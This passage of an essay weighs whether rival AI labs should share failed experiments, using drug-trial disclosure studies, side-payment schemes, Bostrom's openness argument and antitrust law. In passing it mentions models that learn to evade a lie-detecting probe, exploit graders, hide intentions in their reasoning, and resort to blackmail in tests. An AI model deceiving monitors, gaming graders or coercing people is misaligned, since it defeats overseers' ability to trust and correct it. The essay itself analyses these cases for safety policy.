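Most failures also become less valuable to keep secret over time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If the cost of repeating a failed test fell at the same rate, an $8 million test would cost about $2.8 million a year later and $125,000 after four years. Keeping a failure secret for as long as the Super's was kept would then protect very little. The main exceptions are failures that appear only at the largest scale.

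## Should rivals share their failures on purpose?

If rivals usually hear of a lab's important failures within a year anyway, labs could save one another compute by reporting them sooner. The best evidence of what would happen comes from drug development, where companies usually announce when they drop a project and American law requires them to publish the results of many trials.

### How drug companies react when a rival fails

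When a rival's drug fails, a company has one less competitor, but the failure can also be a sign that the company's own drug won't work. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, measured which effect matters more. He followed 10,639 projects, each pairing one drug with one disease, that were in phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. Phase II is the first serious test of whether a drug works in patients.

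Krieger sorted the failures by whether the rival drug treated the same disease and whether it acted on the same target, the molecule in the body that a drug influences. He then compared projects in the six months after such a failure with projects for the same disease that were equally far into phase II but had received no such news.

| What the failed drug shared with the company's own | Change in the rate at which companies dropped their projects |
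|---|---|
| Disease and target | 109% higher |
| Target only | 17% higher |
| Disease only | No significant change |

Companies dropped about 1.2% of projects in an average quarter, so most carried on even after the closest kind of failure. When a failed rival project had only the disease in common with their own, companies facing few competitors became more likely to continue, presumably because they expected a larger share of the market.

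The cancer drug epacadostat shows how such a failure can affect rivals. When its maker, Incyte, announced in spring 2018 that the drug had failed, NewLink Genetics stopped a trial of its own drug for the same target and cited Incyte's failure as a reason. Bristol-Myers Squibb ended three trials of a similar drug, which it had acquired in a $1.25 billion takeover.

Drugs with the same target might also fail at about the same time even if companies learn nothing from each other. Krieger tested this by looking only at projects too young to have finished their own trials, and he got similar results. He also found that companies with projects in phase III, the larger trials that follow phase II, did not react to rivals' phase II failures. Companies seem to trust their own results once they have enough of them.

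Krieger estimates that if drug companies had been unable to learn from rivals with the same target, they would have dropped 129 fewer projects, or 5%, and spent over $2 billion more on trials. But he could not tell whether they were right to stop. Drugs with the same target can differ in their chemistry and side effects, so some of the abandoned drugs might have worked.

Drug companies can also look up which disease and target a rival's drug was for. AI labs lack this advantage, so Birch would often have to guess whether Alder's "weekly blocks" resemble its own.

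### What happened when publication became compulsory

In 2007 Congress required companies to post the results of many clinical trials on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov. Hsu, Lee and colleagues (2024) found in *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation* that companies became about 5% more likely to suspend a drug project after the law and started fewer new ones. Before the law, a company was less likely to suspend a project when rivals suspended theirs, perhaps because it saw only an opening in the market. Once detailed results of rivals' failures were available, it became more likely to suspend its own.

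Other changes at the time, such as the financial crisis, could have had the same effect, so Hsu and colleagues compared diseases that companies mostly studied alone with diseases on which universities also ran many trials. Medical journals had been pressing academics to register their trials publicly since 2004, so the law added less new information about the second group. Suspensions rose more for the diseases that companies mostly studied alone.

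Drugs caused fewer serious side effects after the law, but the number of active drug projects grew much more slowly. Hsu and colleagues estimate that if the diseases where development grew slowly had received as much investment as the others, patients would have lost 7.6 million fewer years to illness.

The 2007 law was a weak test of compulsory disclosure because it let companies keep many failures hidden. It didn't require results for drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had never approved. Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues add in *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development* that the FDA hardly enforced the rest of the law. This makes it harder to credit the law with all the changes that Hsu and colleagues found.

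A 2017 rule extended the duty to report trial results to unapproved drugs. Cunningham and colleagues found that companies then published 75% of their unsuccessful phase II trials within two years, up from 60%. For successful trials, the share rose less, from 85% to 92%.

But trials also slowed down. The median phase II trial took about 900 days, up from about 700 before the rule. The share of phase I trials, the small first tests in people, that companies followed with another trial within a year fell from nearly 70% to below 50%. After 2017, companies were also less likely to start a phase II trial when many related trials had finished but not yet reported results. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that companies were waiting to see rivals' results.

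A lab can earn more by waiting for a rival to test a method and publish the result. Suppose a test costs $1 million and has an even chance of working, and a method that works is worth $3 million to each lab. If Birch runs the test now, it expects $1.5 million in value minus the $1 million cost, or $500,000. If it waits for Alder to publish, it spends the $1 million only if the method works. It then has an even chance of a $2 million profit, so it expects $1 million, minus whatever the delay costs. Alder can make the same calculation, and if both labs wait, neither runs the test.

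The slowdown may have other causes, since much of the evidence compares trials before and after the rule. Other researchers found that companies started more new trials after the change, mostly of existing drugs. AI labs should also be less tempted to wait than drug companies, because a model may lead the market for only a few months. They would be most tempted to wait before running the experiments that use the most compute, and rivals would most like to hear about failures in those same experiments.

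Many companies and researchers still don't publish their clinical trial results. On 30 March 2026 the FDA (2026) wrote to more than 2,200 of them about over 3,000 trials that appeared to lack required results. MedTech Intelligence's *FDA reminds more than 2200 sponsors and researchers to disclose trial results* reports that 29.6% of the trials highly likely to fall under the reporting rules had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov. The FDA can fine offenders up to $10,000 a day, according to RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*.

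Competition seems to affect how well drug companies comply with rules on disclosing clinical trials, but the evidence is mixed. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Mandated Disclosure of Clinical Trials Ignored*, companies disclose less than public institutions do, especially for drugs that face competition. Informa Connect's *Competition shapes how sponsors comply with trial disclosure rules* (2025) describes research in which competition made companies comply sooner but also change their trials' stated objectives more. A company can disguise a failed trial by changing its stated objectives.

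### Could labs pay one another for dead ends?

Akcigit and Liu asked how to make it profitable for companies to report failures they would rather hide, instead of forcing them to by law. In their scheme, two competing firms each deposit money with a neutral third party, and the first to report a dead end receives a fixed payment from the other's deposit. This avoids the problem Arrow described with selling information, because the buyer has committed the money in advance.

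The payment must be large enough that a firm reports a dead end at once, instead of first working alone for a while on the safe line of research. It must also keep a firm that has just hit a dead end from leaving the scheme to protect the secret. Both firms must expect to do better inside the scheme than outside it.

In the drug example, when the safe line is worth $10 million after costs, the smallest payments that get both firms to report their failures are $4.7 million to the slower firm and $1.8 million to the faster one. The slower firm gets more because its report brings a stronger competitor onto the safe line. The scheme recovers about $22 million that the firms would otherwise lose by hiding failures. Akcigit and Liu don't suggest that it is practical, because the right payments depend on the details of their model. They also assume that a firm can prove its failure with research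 data.

AI labs would have difficulty proving to each other that they had run the failed experiments they reported. A drug company registers a trial before running it, so outsiders know what it tested, but an AI lab runs many experiments that nobody outside has heard of. If the scheme paid for every reported failure, the easiest way to earn money would be to think of ideas that will probably fail and report them without running any tests.

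Repeating some of the experiments would not stop labs from reporting untested ideas as failures. Suppose, as in the earlier example of repeated failures, that 10% of ideas are good and a test misses 30% of the good ones. Labs receive $200,000 per report, and the third party reruns one in twenty. If a lab guessed that untested ideas had failed, only 7% of the reruns would contradict it. The fine for a contradicted report would have to be about $57 million to make guessing unprofitable. Honest labs sometimes miss good ideas, so the same fine would cost them an average of about $64,000 per report, nearly a third of the payment.

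The third party would therefore need to see the code and results of the original experiment. The logs that AI agents keep would make this easier. METR, an outside evaluator, already sees confidential material at Anthropic, so labs sometimes allow this kind of access. But a body that held the experiment records of several frontier labs would be an obvious target for spies.

A genuine failure can also be worthless to rivals if none of them would have tried the idea. To avoid paying for such failures, each lab could give the third party a sealed list of the experiments it plans to run, and pay only when another lab's failure matches one of them. A lab that left an idea off its list to avoid the payment would not be warned about it. However, someone would have to judge whether two labs are describing the same idea, and a list of planned experiments may be even more sensitive than a list of failed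 ones.

The third party could instead pay later, according to how much others had used a report. In drug research, patent citations give a partial measure of use. *The Value of Failures in Pharmaceutical R&D* finds that later patents cite patents from failed projects less than those from successful ones, but more than patents with no trial information. In AI, a lab that skips an experiment because of a rival's report has no reason to say so, especially if saying so costs money.

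Funders have sometimes got researchers to share results without paying for each one. Under the Bermuda Principles of 1996, biologists who refused to share their data on the human genome could not get grants. Frontier labs don't depend on grants, so a government would need another form of pressure, such as its contracts with them.

### Do some failures do harm when labs share them?

Even if a scheme worked, some failures might be better kept secret, depending partly on what the lab was trying to do. A capability failure is a failed attempt to make a model stronger, such as Alder's weekly blocks. A safety failure is a failed attempt to make a model safer or to check whether it is safe.

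Sharing capability failures cuts waste, but the labs would spend the compute they saved on other experiments, so AI would probably improve faster. Sharing would also shrink the leader's lead. In the ten-route example, suppose both labs know that one route works, and only Alder has ruled out five. Alder needs three more tests on average and Birch needs 5.5. If each test takes two months, Alder is five months ahead on average. If Alder shares its list, both labs need three tests on average and Alder loses its lead.

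In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explains why a lead could matter. Suppose that making a very advanced AI safe takes six months of extra work after the rest of the system is finished. A lab with a long lead can do the work and stay ahead. In a close race, a lab that did the work would lose its position to a less careful competitor. A safety measure that makes the AI much slower would cause the same problem. The more labs there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without the safeguards.

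Bostrom was writing mainly about open code and algorithms, which narrow the gap between labs more than lists of failures would. His argument also assumes that the leader would use its lead for safety rather than just to extend it.

There are arguments for openness too, several of which Bostrom makes himself. Openness lowers the chance that a small group will control advanced AI and keep the benefits. Labs that expect to share in a rival's success have less reason to cut corners. Openness also does less harm early on, since anything a lab publishes long before the critical stage would have spread by then anyway. In *Clopen AI*, a response to the debate, Krakovna (2016) noted that people working on AI safety disagreed about openness, and that many had good reason to fear power being concentrated in a small group.

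For failures in capabilities research, the benefits and dangers of sharing tend to grow together, because the failures that would save rivals the most compute would also do the most to help them catch up. The case for sharing these failures therefore depends on whether one thinks it would be good or bad for the leading labs to have a smaller lead.

The case for sharing safety failures is stronger. Suppose Alder builds a detector that reads a model's internal activations to tell when the model is lying. It does well in tests, but Alder later finds that a model can learn to evade it. If Birch relies on the same kind of detector, it may release a model it wrongly believes is honest. Much of the harm would fall on the public, but some could fall on Alder, for example if governments responded with stricter rules for every lab. Alder therefore has a reason to warn Birch that it doesn't have with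 weekly blocks.

Bostrom calls openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good, at least if it does not spill over too much" into other kinds of openness. But a lab should not tell everyone about every safety failure. If Alder finds a prompt that makes a released model ignore its safety rules, publishing the prompt would help people misuse the model. Alder can tell the model's developer privately instead.

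### Results that belong to both kinds

Many results concern both capability and safety. A well-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Researchers developed it partly to make AI do what people want, and it also made chatbots useful enough to sell. The profits paid for more research on stronger models. Researchers still disagree about whether RLHF made AI safer overall.

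Failures can be equally hard to classify. DeepSeek's warning that models learn to exploit a trained grader helps a rival avoid both wasting compute and training a model that cheats. A lab that knows how to prevent such cheating has a safer model and probably a better programming assistant to sell.

A lab can sometimes publish a warning without the full method. For example, it could report that models trained against a certain kind of grader learned to fool it, but leave out the training data, the settings and the fix. Other labs would then know what to check for. The warning would still save rivals some compute, but it would help them much less than the working method would. The drawback of leaving out the fix is that a lab that knows about a danger may still not know how to remove it.

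### What do labs tell one another about safety?

AI companies publish some of their safety failures. OpenAI warned in 2025 that models trained not to express bad intentions in their written reasoning may learn to hide them. In October 2026, Google disclosed in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that an accidental training penalty on written reasoning had made a model less open about its shortcuts. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for unsafe behaviour and published what they found.

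A more formal channel is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 essay, describes an agreement the Forum drew up that March. Its signatories, including the four founders, agreed to share information about "threats, vulnerabilities, and capability advances unique to frontier AI". From what the Forum had made public, the agreement did not seem to cover methods of making models safe, and it was unclear how binding it was. A commenter on the essay noted that some industry bodies have real power while others mainly provide good publicity, and did not know which kind the Forum was.

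The essay also gathers evidence that labs withhold safety research. Calvin French-Owen, who had worked at OpenAI, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work was unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said the company did publish most of its work on catastrophic risks, but added that he might be unusually good at ignoring pressure. Steven Adler, a former employee, said he had met resistance to publishing research that drew attention to such risks. A senior researcher at Anthropic said colleagues were generally free to publish but weighed the benefit against the effort.

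A former OpenAI policy researcher said it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. Such a rule would delay reports of safety failures in particular, because a lab often learns that a method doesn't work long before it finds one that does.

These are the recollections of a few people, and some may be out of date. According to the essay, lack of time probably explains most of the unpublished work, but companies may also have commercial reasons not to publish. Business customers pay for reliable models, so a safety method can be a selling point. Publishing a problem can also bring bad press. When Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude had resorted to blackmail in tests, for example, many news stories treated this as a fault of Claude in particular.

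The essay compares this with self-driving cars. Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) interviewed people in that industry about why companies rarely share crash data. The interviewees saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage, and some worried that the data would reveal how their systems worked. One said, "The data is the new gold". The researchers suggested that regulators require companies to share essential safety knowledge but let them keep design details private.

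### What does competition law allow?

Companies that want to share failures also have to consider antitrust law, which forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. American courts usually weigh the benefits of an information exchange against its effect on competition, and they are especially suspicious when companies share prices, costs or future plans. Alder could probably tell Birch why its weekly blocks failed, but telling Birch that it will release no model with long-term memory before 2028 would be much riskier.

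U.S. antitrust law allows some joint research between rivals. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 requires courts to weigh a joint project's benefits before ruling it illegal. Companies that notify the government of the project can be liable only for the actual damage they cause, instead of the usual three times that amount.

Sharing becomes dangerous when companies combine it with an agreement to compete less. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to hold back devices that reduce pollution. The companies had been sharing their research on these devices, and the settlement restricted their exchange of confidential information about them. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required, even though they had the technology to do so.

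AI labs could run into the same problem. They could defend an agreement to warn one another about failed safety methods by pointing to its public benefits. But an agreement not to do more safety testing than one another would look much like the carmakers' deal. A private exchange of capability failures among the three leading companies could put smaller competitors at a disadvantage, and a court might count that against it. A lab that decides alone to publish a failure avoids most of these difficulties because it has made no agreement.

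A payment scheme like Akcigit and Liu's would need an agreement between competitors, so labs would probably want the government's approval before they joined. Congress could also pass an antitrust exemption, as it did in 2015 for companies that share information about cyber threats. That law was set to expire after ten years. An exemption for AI safety failures would have to define which failures count, and results like DeepSeek's warning about graders would be hard to classify.
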